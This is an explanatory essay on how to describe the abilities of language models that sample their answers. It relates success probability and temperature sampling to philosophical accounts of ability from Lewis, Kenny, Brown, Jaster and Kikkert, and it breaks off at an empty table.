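# Ability, reliability and lucky success in sampled language models

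## A model that is right once in a thousand tries

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually choose their words partly at random. The same model can therefore answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next, which makes it hard to state what a model is able to do. For example, researchers might give a model a hard mathematics problem 1,000 times, in the same words each time, and get one correct answer. One observer might conclude that the model can solve the problem, while another might point to the 999 wrong answers and say that it got lucky.

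Philosophers have long had much the same argument about people. Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, explains why both replies are appealing. Once someone has sunk a putt or surfed a wave, we have to concede that they were able to. Yet "I can surf that wave", spoken from the beach, is a strong claim, because it implies that surfing the wave is within the speaker's control. A single ride would not prove that, since "flukes do happen". The first observer of the model is judging a success that has already happened, while the second is considering the next attempt.

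### How one prompt gives many answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it has a fixed vocabulary of them, often tens of thousands or more. The user's question, called the prompt, goes in as a string of tokens. The model then computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, roughly a measure of how well that token would continue the text, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

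$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token until it draws the token that marks the end of the answer.

The temperature controls how often the program draws lower-scoring tokens. With only two possible tokens, scored 2 and 0, the first would be drawn about 88% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 98% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the program by convention takes the top-scoring token every time, so the thousand answers would be nearly identical. The example assumes ordinary random drawing.

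Sampled answers diverge as they get longer, because each sampled token becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next probabilities. Suppose a geometry problem can be solved only with a reflection trick, and the model opens with coordinates 95% of the time and with the reflection 1% of the time. The rest of the solution has to continue from whichever opening the program draws.

One answer drawn in this way is a sample, or an attempt. The success probability, written $p$, is the chance that a single sample is correct, with the prompt and the settings fixed. It has an exact definition. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it, and $p$ is the sum of these products over all the answers that count as correct:

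$$p = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} P(y \mid \text{prompt})$$

Nobody can compute this sum for a real problem because there are too many possible answers, so researchers estimate $p$ by drawing samples and counting the correct ones. One success in 1,000 suggests that $p$ is about 0.001, though we need statistics to tell how precise an estimate from a single success is.

Two features of $p$ matter for the argument about luck. First, the softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so under plain sampling any text that fits within the length limit, including a correct proof, has some chance of appearing. (Many developers cut off the least likely tokens before drawing, which rules some texts out.) Second, $p$ is the same for every attempt. A person throwing a thousand darts gets tired and may also improve, but the model starts each sample from the same prompt, with the same weights and no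 memory of earlier samples, so the count of successes estimates a single fixed rate.

### Repeating a question and varying it

Calling a model "unreliable" can mean that it gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, or that it solves one problem but fails on a similar one, such as the same problem with different numbers. A model could solve a particular problem 999 times in 1,000 but fail whenever the wording changes. Another could have a one-in-a-thousand chance on every problem of a certain kind, however it is worded.

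Test scores often don't separate ability from reliability. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of 100 questions and gets 50 right. It might always solve 50 of the questions and never solve the rest, or it might have an even chance on every question. The expected score is the average of the success probability $p$ over the questions, which is one half in both cases. Only repeated attempts at the same questions would distinguish the two models.

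A puzzle in Kittle's *On General and Non-General Abilities* (2022) helps with the second kind of variation. Marvin can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to one particular song, whose every beat he knows. Margot can do it to any music, but neither can do it in silence. Both have the ability, and Margot's covers a wider range of circumstances. A model that solves a problem only under one exact wording is like Marvin. The range doesn't determine the success rate, since Marvin might succeed every time he hears his song or only one time in ten. The thousand identical prompts test only one set of circumstances, so anything the single success shows is about the rate.

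### In general, and on this occasion

Kittle's puzzle is about how wide an ability is. He distinguishes this from another sense in which an ability can be general, for which the standard illustration is the tennis player in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010). A trained player stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball, and nothing prevents her from serving. A second player, just as well trained, is miles from any court and has no racquet. The second player can serve in the sense that she has learned how and has done it many times, but in another sense she can't serve now.

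She keeps a general ability, a standing fact about her, but lacks the ability on this occasion, which philosophers call a specific ability. The encyclopedia credits the distinction to Honoré (1964), in *Can and Can't*, and to Mele (2003), in *Agents' abilities*. *Agents' abilities* opens with Mele's own case. He is able to golf, but not just now, because he is in his office, which is too small to hold a golf course.

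The difference in the tennis case comes down to opportunity, but a lack of opportunity can't explain why the model failed 999 times in 1,000 attempts. Unlike a capable player who usually lacks a racquet, the model had everything it needed on each attempt. It was running, the whole problem was in the prompt, and there was room for a full answer.

The distinction still helps, because "the model can solve this problem" is ambiguous in the same way. It may be a claim about the model in general, or about one attempt, say attempt 612, that gave the correct answer. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, describes a human case with nearly the same odds. Susie is an ordinary five-year-old who throws darts wildly and hits the bullseye by luck about once in a thousand throws. He assumes everyone will agree that doing something once doesn't show that you can do it in general. Susie can't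 hit bullseyes in general. On his account, the dispute is about whether she was able to hit the bullseye at 3 pm, when her dart did land there.

Applied to the model, this suggests that the two observers may partly be making different claims. The first has good grounds for saying that the model was able to solve the problem on attempt 612. The second denies that the model has a standing ability, and can cite 999 failures. They disagree only if the first also claims a standing ability, or if the second denies that the model was able to solve the problem even on attempt 612. People do hold both of those positions. It is also easier to infer a standing ability from one success with a model than with a child, because the model that produced attempt 612 is identical to the one anyone can run tomorrow.

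Single failures raise the same issue in reverse. A good golfer who misses an easy putt can still sink putts like it. Everyone agrees that a standing ability is compatible with some failures, but people disagree about how many.

### The roll of a six

Mele's second distinction, which bears more directly on luck, is between simple ability and the ability to do something intentionally. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll a six, because she did it. But she had no control over which face came up, so she lacked the ability to roll a six intentionally. Mele adds a third, more reliable level of ability, which he connects with promising. A sensible person would not, for example, promise to roll a six tomorrow.

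Philosophers disagree about how much control an intentional ability requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that simple and intentional ability may be the two ends of a scale, and it cites Mandelkern as objecting to the idea that some sense of "able" requires control.

A high success rate does not by itself show ability, because it can come entirely from the odds of the game. A person rolling a die has a one in six chance of a six, more than 160 times the model's chance on the mathematics problem, but nobody credits the roller with an ability to roll sixes. The roller has no control over the result, where control means how far the result depends on the agent's own powers rather than on chance.

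The converse also holds, so a rare success need not be a fluke. What matters is how often someone with no relevant competence would succeed. Suppose the answer to the problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, as it is in some school competitions. Blind guessing then succeeds once in a thousand tries, and one correct answer in 1,000 gives no sign of mathematical competence whatever. Now suppose the task is to write out a proof 500 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chance of producing any one particular proof by picking tokens blindly is about 1 in $10^{2349}$, and even if there are a great many acceptable proofs, blind picking will not find one. A model that writes a valid proof once in a thousand tries owes nearly all of that success to what it learned in training. Luck played some part, since the draw could easily have gone another way, but it was luck in drawing from odds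 that training had already made enormously better than chance. (A model that had memorised the proof from its training text would beat blind picking too, so the comparison shows that the success has a source in the model without showing what the source is.)

"The model got lucky" is therefore true in both cases if it means only that the successful attempt was improbable. But it is a much worse description of the proof than of the guessed number, even though $p$ is the same.

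Whether this vocabulary fits a computer program matters little for the present puzzle. The model has a success rate, something produces that rate, and people will go on using "can" when they report it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reserves the word "ability" for agents and their actions, so a glass has a disposition to break when struck, but not an ability to. Whether a language model is an agent is disputed. *Agents' Abilities* (Jaster 2020) also admits abilities for behaviour that is not action, such as smelling or digesting.

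### What hangs on the word "can"

Each observer can appeal to a philosophical account of ability. According to the possibility account, "S can do A" is true when S does A in at least one relevant possible situation. This makes the first observer right, provided that the thousand attempts count as relevant situations, because one of them contains a correct answer. Under the reliability condition, having an ability requires succeeding often enough in the relevant cases. Jaster, who defends a view of this sort, speaks of success across "a sufficient proportion" of possible situations and calls the rival position "possibilism". This condition favours the second observer on any threshold that people would ordinarily set, although the word "ability" doesn't specify one and the debate is far from settled.

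The practical consequences depend not only on which account is correct but also on whether the user has a checker, meaning a program, person or suite of tests that decides which of many samples is correct. A model with a $p$ of 0.001 is useful to a mathematician who has a program that verifies proofs line by line. She can run the model several thousand times overnight, let the program discard the failures, and will probably have a proof by morning. A student who asks the same model once, and cannot tell a sound proof from a bad one, has a 999 in 1,000 chance of getting a wrong answer and would do better to leave the question unanswered.

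Suppose the model has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of writing a program that breaks into a certain computer network. If an intruder can test each attempt privately on a copy of the network, he can fail many times with little consequence and will know when an attempt works, so the model is dangerous. If he can test only on the real network, which locks him out after three failed attempts, his chance of getting in is about 0.3%. The reliability condition, with any ordinary threshold, gives "cannot" in both cases, and the possibility account gives "can" in both. To judge the risk, the network's owner needs to know $p$, how many attempts an intruder gets, and whether the intruder can tell which attempt works.

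## Ability as possibility, and the cases of lucky success brought against it

If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, then it is possible for the model to solve it. If "can" simply means "it is possible", the first observer is right and the 999 failures are irrelevant. This reading of "can" grew out of modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. In 1951 the logician Georg Henrik von Wright explained "Jones can speak German" as "it is possible for Jones to make himself understood in German". He left open whether abilities follow the same formal rules as other kinds of possibility. Kenny (1976), in *Human abilities and dynamic modalities*, argued that they don't.

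### "Can" as compatibility with the facts

Logicians describe possibility in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. Something is possible if it happens in at least one relevant world, and necessary if it happens in all of them. The relevant worlds vary. For example, rain is possible on Earth if we consider worlds with Earth's present climate, but perhaps not if we consider only worlds where Earth has the climate of Mars.

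The philosopher David Lewis applied this idea to ability in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976). On his account, to say that something can happen is to say that it is compatible with certain facts, and the context of the conversation settles which ones. An ape can't speak Finnish, because its larynx and nervous system rule it out. Lewis's larynx and nervous system allow it, so in that sense he can. But he has never learned the language, and if we count his lack of training among the facts, he can't speak Finnish either. Both statements about him are true, relative to different sets of facts.

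Kratzer (1977), in *What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean*, gave the two words the same kind of treatment wherever they occur in ordinary speech. Something must be so if it follows logically from the facts or rules the speaker has in view, and it can be so if it is compatible with them. For example, "You can park here" means that parking here is compatible with the regulations.

Applied to ability, this gives the possibility account: S can do A if and only if S does A in some world that agrees with ours on the relevant facts, which context selects. In symbols,

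$$\text{“S can do A” is true at } w \iff \text{S does A in some } w' \text{ such that } w\,R_c\,w'$$

where $R_c$ links each world $w$ to the worlds that match it on the facts that matter in context $c$.

The account handles ordinary cases well, including failures. Lewis imagines Tom, a trained sniper with an excellent rifle, who misses an easy target twenty yards away because a noise distracts him. Tom was able to hit the target, because hitting it was compatible with his skill, the rifle and the clear line of fire. As Lewis puts it, "lack of luck is not a temporary lack of ability". The account also explains the difference between a general ability and an ability on an occasion without giving "can" two meanings. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane can ride her bike if we hold fixed only stable facts about her body, but can't if we also hold fixed that someone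 has stolen the bike.

On this view, "can't" is also as strong as it sounds. If S does A in no relevant world, then S won't do A, however often S tries. Mandelkern (2024), in *Multi-modal and conditional views*, points out that people use the word this way, since "I can't hit the dartboard" means more than that the speaker has no guaranteed way of hitting it. A company that announced its model can't write a working computer virus would mislead people if the model wrote one once in a thousand tries.

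### Lucky successes

Kenny gives examples of people who do something that, in his view, they are not able to do. A hopeless darts player hits the bullseye once in a lifetime and couldn't repeat it. Kenny himself can never remember whether "seize" is an exception to the rule about "i" before "e", so he guesses and gets it right half the time. He also mentions Pope Pius XII, who used to address American servicemen in English by reciting speeches that an Irish monsignor had written for him. The Pope spoke English, but he wasn't able to speak it in the normal sense.

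The darts player and the speller are counterexamples to a principle that logicians call T:

$$A \rightarrow \Diamond A$$

The diamond means "possibly", so the formula reads "if A, then possibly A". For abilities it becomes "if S does A, S can do A". Philosophers often discuss a slightly weaker form, the Success principle, according to which anyone who tries to do something and does it was able to do it.

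The possibility account implies T. The things that context holds fixed are facts about the actual world, so the actual world is one of the relevant worlds. If S does A in the actual world, S does A in some relevant world, and so S can do A. The hopeless player did hit the bullseye, so on this account he can hit it. Kenny thinks this conclusion plainly false. His objection isn't only to rarity, because he regards each correct guess at "seize" as a further counterexample, although his success rate there is 500 times that of Susie, the child who hits one bullseye in a thousand throws.

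As an exception, he allows that a single performance can establish an ability if the task is too difficult or complicated for the success to be luck. His example is pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls. A valid 500-token proof is a similar case, because picking tokens blindly would practically never produce one.

A defender of the possibility account can give up T and keep possible worlds. K, the weakest of the standard modal logics, places no conditions on which worlds are relevant to which, so a world need not be relevant to itself. Suppose the relevant worlds for the darts player are those where his throws go as they usually do. The world of his one bullseye isn't among them, so that throw doesn't make it true that he can hit the bullseye.

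Mandelkern (2024) points out a drawback of this reply in *The existential theory and Kenny’s challenges*, which is that T can fail only if context holds fixed something that isn't a fact. In this case, context holds fixed that the throw went in the usual way, when it didn't.

Denying that a lucky success shows ability is fairly easy for general abilities, since what someone can generally do depends on much more than one throw. Kenny thought that all abilities are general in this way. It is much harder for an ability on a particular occasion, because to deny that the player was able to hit the bullseye with the throw that hit it, we have to ignore the throw that took place. Mandelkern concludes that he was able to, partly because of how people judge the chances of such hits.

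### The pack of cards

Kenny's other objection is more serious, because K doesn't help with it. If someone hands him a pack of cards, he says, he is able to produce on request one that is either black or red. But he isn't able to produce a red one on request, and he isn't able to produce a black one on request either. This conflicts with a second principle of modal logic:

$$\Diamond(A \lor B) \rightarrow (\Diamond A \lor \Diamond B)$$

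If it is possible that A or B, then it is possible that A or it is possible that B. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that "A or B" is possible. Then there is a relevant world where A or B happens.
2. In that world, at least one of the two happens.
3. If it is A, then A happens in a relevant world, so A is possible. If it is B, then B is possible.

Now let A be drawing a red card and B drawing a black one. Kenny can draw a card that is red or black, so on the possibility account there is a relevant world where he does. If the card in that world is red, the account implies that he can draw a red card, and if it is black, that he can draw a black one. Kenny says he can do neither.

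The proof does not depend on which worlds are relevant, or on whether the actual world is one of them, so the principle holds in K and for whatever facts the context selects. Other possibility words obey the principle. For example, if the next card might be red or black, then it might be red or it might be black. Kenny concluded, in a 1975 version of the argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that "ability is not any kind of possibility".

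In this example, Kenny uses the words "on request" to describe the ability to produce the right colour whenever someone asks for it, and one lucky draw isn't enough for that. Without those words, many people would say that anyone can draw a red card from a full pack, since half the cards are red.

Mandelkern raises the related doubt that Kenny's restatement of "I can" as "I can bring it about that", though easier to put into logical notation, may mean something stronger. In another of Kenny's examples, the President of the United States can bring it about that Moscow is destroyed, but can't bring it about that Moscow either is or isn't destroyed, since that is true whatever he does. Mandelkern accepts this as a point about "bringing about" but doubts that it extends to "can".

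So a defender of the possibility account may insist that the player can draw a red card in the plain sense of "can". This is consistent, but that sense of "can" doesn't distinguish him from someone who has marked the cards.

### Sets of worlds

Mark Brown's *On the logic of ability* (1988) offers a way to accept Kenny's judgements without abandoning possible worlds. It links each world to sets of worlds, which Brown calls clusters, rather than to single worlds as in the standard account. Each cluster corresponds to an action and contains all the ways that the action could turn out. "S can bring it about that A" is true if A happens in every world of some relevant cluster.

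Suppose the player takes the top card from a shuffled pack. The cluster for that action includes a world for each of the 52 cards that might be on top. He draws a red or a black card in all 52 worlds, so he can draw a red or black card. In 26 of them the card is black, so taking the top card doesn't guarantee a red one, and neither does taking any other card. Likewise, the darts player's cluster includes the throw that hits and a great many misses, so hitting the bullseye doesn't show that he can hit it.

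Mandelkern sums up the idea as a "possibly" followed by a "necessarily", meaning that S could do something that would ensure A. Each operator obeys ordinary modal logic, but the combination breaks both of the principles that Kenny rejected. Kenny had suggested something similar, with separate symbols for "possibly" and "bringing about".

The reply works only if we choose the clusters carefully. Suppose the seventh card from the top is red. The player can take the seventh card, and if the order of the pack is one of the fixed facts, this guarantees him a red card. To get Kenny's answer, we have to include worlds where the pack is in a different order, because the player doesn't know the order. Similarly, Kenny can write the letters s, e, i, z, e, which spell the word correctly, but he has no way to tell that this is the spelling to write. The clusters therefore have to take account of what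 the person knows, which is not part of the bare idea of possibility.

Brown's condition is also very demanding. Mandelkern describes a good darts player who often hits the bullseye but has no way to guarantee it. On Brown's account, "I can't hit a bullseye" is true when she says it, and most people would hesitate to agree. Or suppose someone is about to draw a card and will win if it is a club. Nothing he can do guarantees a club, but "I can't win" is still the wrong thing for him to say.

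### A model that has to guess

We can adapt the card case to a language model. Suppose an examiner multiplies some large prime numbers together, keeps them secret, and asks a model whether the product has an even number of prime factors. The program can sample only "Yes" or "No", and the model gives both the same score. Every sample is then either right or wrong, so the model can certainly give an answer that is one or the other, but it is harder to say whether it can give the right one.

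The possibility account implies that the model can give the right answer and can also give the wrong one, because half of the possible samples are right and half are wrong. Someone who shares Kenny's view of the cards would say that the model can do neither, because nothing in the model makes the answer come out right or wrong. Brown's account gives the same result as Kenny's here, since the draw guarantees an answer but not a correct one.

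A model with a fixed prompt is a simpler case than a person with a pack of cards. The person can choose which card to take, but the model only draws an answer from a fixed probability distribution, so there is only one cluster, which contains every answer it might draw. Brown's condition then requires every possible answer to be correct, so the success probability $p$ must equal 1. The possibility account, if it counts every answer the model might draw, requires only that at least one of them be correct, so $p$ must be greater than 0.

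Both conditions are nearly useless under plain sampling, which gives every text some chance of being produced. A model that adds two and two correctly in all but one of a million samples fails Brown's condition, and so does every other model on every question. Under the possibility account, every model passes on any question whose answer is short enough to fit in the output. The interesting differences between models are in probabilities of success between 0 and 1, which neither account distinguishes.

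### A program for which every text is possible

Philosophers of machine learning test the possibility account with an extreme imagined case, a program called UNIFORM. It looks to a user like an ordinary language model, but it ignores its prompt and draws each token from the whole vocabulary with equal probability.

With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, a text that is $n$ tokens long, counting the marker that ends it, has probability

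$$P = \frac{1}{V^n}$$

For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a ten-token answer, this is about 1 in $10^{47}$. The probability of any finite text is above zero, so in some possible world UNIFORM answers a Finnish question in perfect Finnish, and in another it proves a famous conjecture, provided that the conjecture has a proof. If every possible draw counts as a relevant world, UNIFORM has every ability that a program can show by producing text.

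Under plain sampling, every real model with the same vocabulary and length limit as UNIFORM has the same set of possible texts. If ability is just possibility, all these models have the same abilities as UNIFORM, and training makes no difference to what a model can do. The philosophers who devised UNIFORM think very few ability claims are true of it, and they use it to argue that any account of model capabilities must require reliability.

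A supporter of Lewis could reply that nobody uses "can" this way. When Lewis says that he can speak Finnish, he has certain facts about his anatomy in mind. In a conversation about hiring an interpreter, he would consider other facts and say that he can't. Someone who asks what a model can do also has some facts in mind, and those facts will rule out the worlds where UNIFORM happens to prove a theorem. The supporter still has to say which facts these could be.

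### Which facts to hold fixed

If we hold fixed the model, the prompt and the sampling settings, nearly every text remains possible under plain sampling, as UNIFORM shows. These still seem the natural things to hold fixed, since a researcher controls them.

Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, makes the same objection to Lewis's own example. Lewis can't speak Finnish relative to the fact that he never learned it, yet it is logically possible to speak a language one never learned. Garrett adds that the ape's speaking Finnish is logically compatible with the facts about its larynx. We might deal with the ape by also holding the laws of nature fixed, if its throat physically can't make the sounds. But no law of nature prevents a person with a normal throat from babbling at random and happening to produce a sentence of Finnish, and UNIFORM is in the same position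 as that person.

We could also hold fixed the seed, the number from which a computer usually calculates its "random" draws. With the same seed, software and hardware, the program will normally produce the same text again. If we hold the seed fixed along with everything else, the only possible text is the one the program actually produced. The model was then able to solve the problem on attempt 612 and unable to on the 999 attempts that failed, so being able to solve the problem is the same as solving it.

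Lewis thought that fatalists, who reason like this about human beings, present facts we normally treat as irrelevant as if they were relevant, and so conclude that we can do only what we actually do. These are mostly facts about the future, such as that a person isn't going to vote for a certain party. The computer has the seed before the attempt begins, though, so Lewis would need another reason to leave it out. The most likely reason is that the seed is a matter of luck, and lack of luck isn't lack of ability. But if we set aside everything that is a matter of luck, only the model, the prompt and the settings remain, and nearly every text is possible again.

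Mandelkern finds the same difficulty with Susie. If we hold fixed only local facts about her, which are compatible with her hitting a bullseye, then "Susie can hit a bullseye" is true, though many people would hesitate to say so. If we hold fixed enough facts to make it false, we should be willing to say "Susie can't hit a bullseye", but we aren't while it is still possible that she will.

Some choices between these extremes do separate a trained model from UNIFORM. For example, if a developer cuts off the least likely tokens, we might count only the texts the model can still produce. But the cutoff is itself a rule about probability, and a developer can change what the model "can" do by moving it.

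Another choice is to count only a fixed number of attempts, say the first thousand. UNIFORM won't produce a proof in a thousand attempts, while a model with a $p$ of 0.001 has a fair chance of doing so. But that model also has about a 37% chance of getting no correct answer in a thousand attempts, and about a 99% chance of getting none in ten. The verdict depends on luck and on how many attempts we allow, so limiting the attempts amounts to setting a rather noisy threshold for $p$, even though the limit isn't stated as a probability.

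A more promising idea comes from notes that Lewis's editors published after his death. As Garrett reports them, S is able to do A if there is no obstacle to it, where an obstacle is something that prevents S from doing A and "wouldn't go away if things were just a little different". For a language model, we could measure "a little different" by the number of random draws that would have to change. In the geometry problem that needs a reflection, a failed attempt might have succeeded if a single early draw had gone the other way, whereas UNIFORM would need nearly all of its draws to change. This test handles long proofs correctly, and it counts draws regardless of how likely they were. But the model that guesses "Yes" or "No" is always one draw away from the right answer, so it too counts as able to give it.

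We might instead count only worlds where the answer comes from a computation that works out the solution. This rules out both UNIFORM and the guesser, again without appeal to probability. One difficulty is defining "working out the solution" without relying on the idea of ability, which the account is supposed to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this worry about attempts to complete the possibility account in general.

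Suppose someone solves that problem. The guesser works nothing out, so there are no relevant worlds where it answers the examiner's question. It follows that it can't even give an answer that is right or wrong, yet it does so every time. This is Kenny's card argument again: if a context makes both "it can give the right answer" and "it can give the wrong answer" false, it also makes "it can give a right-or-wrong answer" false. The only way out is to use a larger set of worlds for the last claim than for the other two. Lewis's account lets context change between sentences, but he told his readers to choose one set of facts and keep to it.

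## Accounts that require a rate of success or control

UNIFORM might write a correct proof by accident, but it wouldn't write one because somebody asked for it. The possibility account has no place for this difference, and an older tradition starts from it. David Hume, in the eighteenth century, thought of liberty as a power to move if we choose to move and to stay still if we choose that. Twentieth-century philosophers turned the idea into the conditional analysis of ability:

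$$\text{S can do A} \iff \text{if S tried to do A, S would do A}$$

Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, traces how the conditional analysis came to use the word "tried". G. E. Moore used "chose" in 1912, and meant to cover only the abilities that matter for free will. Critics replied that people do many things without first choosing to. "Tried" assumes less, because on the usual understanding, trying to sink a putt is the stroke itself, described in a way that leaves open whether the ball goes in, rather than a mental event that comes before the stroke.

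Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can try to do anything, but people say "able to" of many things that don't try. Kittle's examples include an enzyme that isn't able to digest certain proteins and a detector that physicists hoped would be able to detect the Higgs boson. For a model, we can read "if S tried" as "if someone gave S the problem". The analysis then gives the correct result for UNIFORM, which can't prove things because it would produce nonsense if given a problem that needs a 500-token proof.

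### One missed putt

J. L. Austin's 1956 objection concerns a good golfer who tries to sink an easy putt and misses. Most people would say he could have sunk it. But it is false that he would have sunk it if he had tried, because he did try.

Retellings differ over why the golfer missed. Vetter, in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, has a gust of wind carry the ball away, while in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he simply misses. Philosophers who treat abilities as dispositions can say that the wind only interfered with the golfer's ability, just as bubble wrap keeps a glass from breaking when struck but leaves it fragile. This explanation doesn't cover a sampled model that draws a wrong answer, because nothing interferes with the model. The process that produces its right answers has produced a wrong one, as happens to a golfer who misses in still air. If one such miss proved inability,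 a model that answered a question correctly 99 times in 100 would be unable to answer it.

A defender can say that the conditional describes only ability on an occasion. On this reading, the golfer lacked an ability for that one stroke that he generally has, and the model was able to solve the mathematics problem on attempt 612 but not on the other 999. This is consistent, but it makes ability on an occasion the same as success, as holding the seed fixed also did.

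The conditional analysis runs into trouble partly because of the word "would". On Lewis's theory of such conditionals, roughly, "if S tried, S would succeed" is true when S succeeds in all the most similar situations where S tries. The model's samples differ only in the random draw, so it is hard to see why any should count as more similar than the rest. The conditional is then true only if every possible sample is correct. Some philosophers preferred "might" to "would", and on that reading one correct possible sample is enough. The analysis therefore requires a success probability of 1 on the first reading and above 0 on the second. Brown's account and the possibility account already gave these two conditions, and neither distinguishes one real model from another.

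Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2017) revised the analysis by separating what the agent tries to do from what the agent achieves. On their version, S is able to do A if some action is practically available to S such that, if S tried to do that action, S would do A. For example, few people can lower their pulse just by trying to, but they can sit down and breathe slowly, which will lower it. The revision also implies that the golfer was able to sink the ball, because it would have gone in if he had aimed an inch further left, and aiming there was practically available to him.

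The revision may credit too many people with abilities. Kenny's card player could try taking the seventh card, and if that card happens to be red, the revision implies that he can draw a red card, unless we say that taking it isn't "practically available" to somebody who doesn't know what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the 2017 paper doesn't explain this phrase without relying on the notion of ability. Kittle sees a similar gap and argues that the revision still fails against an objection from Keith Lehrer (1968), in which a man with a pathological horror of red sweets would take one if he tried, but can't because he can't bring himself to try.

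The revision changes nothing for a model with a fixed prompt. Unlike the golfer, who can aim in many ways, the model can only draw an answer.

### A sufficient proportion of situations

Jaster gives up the conditional and counts. On her success view, S has the ability to do A if and only if S does A in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which S intends to do A:

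$$\frac{\text{relevant situations in which S intends to do A and does it}}{\text{relevant situations in which S intends to do A}} \;\geq\; \theta$$

Theta stands for whatever proportion is sufficient. Jaster calls the fraction the agent's modal success rate. She distinguishes it from the agent's track record, which is the same fraction for the agent's actual attempts. Ability consists in the modal rate, and the track record is evidence about it. The golfer's miss goes into his track record but barely affects what we should believe about his modal rate.

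The thousand samples are a track record in this sense. The modal success rate depends on what we count. If we count each possible text once, the fraction that solves the problem is the same for every model with the same vocabulary and length limit, including UNIFORM, because they all have the same possible texts. The models differ in how often they draw each text, so we have to count draws. The modal success rate is then the success probability $p$, with the prompt and settings fixed.

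Jaster states the view in terms of intentions because she begins with actions. She extends it to abilities that don't involve action by using the more general terms of a trigger and a successful response. A prompt can be the trigger and a correct answer the successful response, whether or not the model intends anything.

The success view also explains Kenny's cards. Suppose that the sufficient proportion is 90%. A player who intends to draw a card that is red or black always succeeds, but when he intends to draw a red one he succeeds half the time, and the same goes for black. So he has the ability to draw a red-or-black card, but not the ability to draw a red card or the ability to draw a black one. The principle that defeated the possibility account fails for proportions, since a set can contain 90% of the situations when neither of its halves does. The success view also handles the hopeless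 darts player, because one bullseye hardly raises his success rate.

Abilities also come in degrees, and Jaster argues that the possibility account can't explain this. It requires only one successful situation, and better and worse archers both have that. On the success view, the better archer hits the target in a higher proportion of the situations in which she intends to.

Reliability isn't the only thing that makes one person more able than another. A pianist who always plays a piece badly is perfectly reliable, and somebody who plays it beautifully has more ability. Jaster calls this second dimension achievement. She gives each performance a value from 0, for one too poor to count, to 1, for an ideal one, and proposes a toy formula for the overall rate:

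$$SR = (m \times R) + (n \times A)$$

Here $R$ is the proportion of successes, $A$ is the average value of the performances with failures counted as 0, and $m$ and $n$ are weights that depend on what matters in the context. Suppose one pianist gets through the piece in nine situations out of ten, with a value of 0.5 each time, and another gets through it in only five, but flawlessly, with a value of 1 each time. The first has $R = 0.9$ and $A = 0.45$, and the second has $R = 0.5$ and $A = 0.5$. The first pianist scores higher, 1.35 to 1.0, if both dimensions have a weight of 1, but the second scores higher, 0.5 to 0.45, if only achievement ($A$) counts.

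The formula counts each failure twice, since a failure lowers both $A$ and $R$. Jaster doesn't insist on the details. For a problem whose answers are only right or wrong, every success has a value of 1, so $A$ equals $R$ and the second term adds no information.

Her remarks on averages apply more widely. We sometimes judge people by their best performance, as when we ask which of two pianists is capable of the finer performance. We may judge an emergency doctor by the worst outcomes and a fund manager by the average. The mathematician with a proof checker has reason to judge a model by its best sample in a thousand, while the student who asks once should judge it by its average.

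### A good chance and a settled result

In the success view, the link between agent and result is a proportion. Malte Willer (2021) describes it instead as having a good chance of success, which is close to Jaster's idea. For Melissa Fusco (2020), the agent's own powers must settle the result.

In an easy game of chance, you can have a high rate of success without control. Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, describes a game in which you name a number from one to six, roll a die, and win unless that number comes up. Your chance of winning is five in six, but you win by luck, and nothing you do makes winning more likely. You have the ability to win this game if ability requires only a good chance of success, but not if it requires that your powers settle the result.

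Kikkert (2022), in *Ability’s Two Dimensions of Robustness*, objects to proportions on other grounds. Her example is a translator working through a text one sentence at a time. Suppose that she gets each sentence right with a probability of 99%, that her errors are independent, and that we count a success as an exercise of ability if its probability was at least 90%. Then every sentence she translates correctly is an exercise of her ability. But the chance of getting all of a 200-sentence text right is

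$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

so if she does get through it without a mistake, the whole translation counts as lucky. Kikkert finds this unacceptable. Somebody who exercises the ability to translate each sentence of a text has, she thinks, exercised the ability to translate the text.

A series of skilled successes may still be lucky as a whole. If a basketball player who sinks 90% of her free throws sank a hundred in a row, most people would call the streak lucky, even though each shot was skilled. Similarly, a language model can fail at a long proof because the small risks of a bad token add up over the answer.

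Kikkert's remedy is to replace the proportion with local control. An agent has local control over doing A when she would succeed in all of the nearest situations, those that differ only slightly from the actual one and are at least as normal for the task. Brown required success in every outcome of an action, whereas Kikkert allows failures in distant situations and measures the degree of control by how far away the nearest failure is.

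Attempt 612 has very little local control on this measure. If the problem needs a reflection, one different draw at the opening would have led to a route that fails. It is less clear how much local control a good model has. All the draws at a given temperature seem equally normal, but if every possible draw counts as near, a model that is right 99% of the time never has local control, and again only a success probability of 1 meets the condition. We could avoid this by measuring distance by how improbable the draws would have to be before the answer went wrong, but that would bring probability back into an account that was supposed to do without it.

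Kikkert's two dimensions are local control and global availability, which is how widely the act is open to the agent across different circumstances. A learner driver may park one car in one space with full control, meaning she would have managed even if things had been slightly different, and still be unable to park in most streets. The two dimensions yield four kinds of claim, and the distinction between them corresponds roughly to the difference between asking a model the same question repeatedly and varying the question.

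| Kind of claim | Example | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|---|
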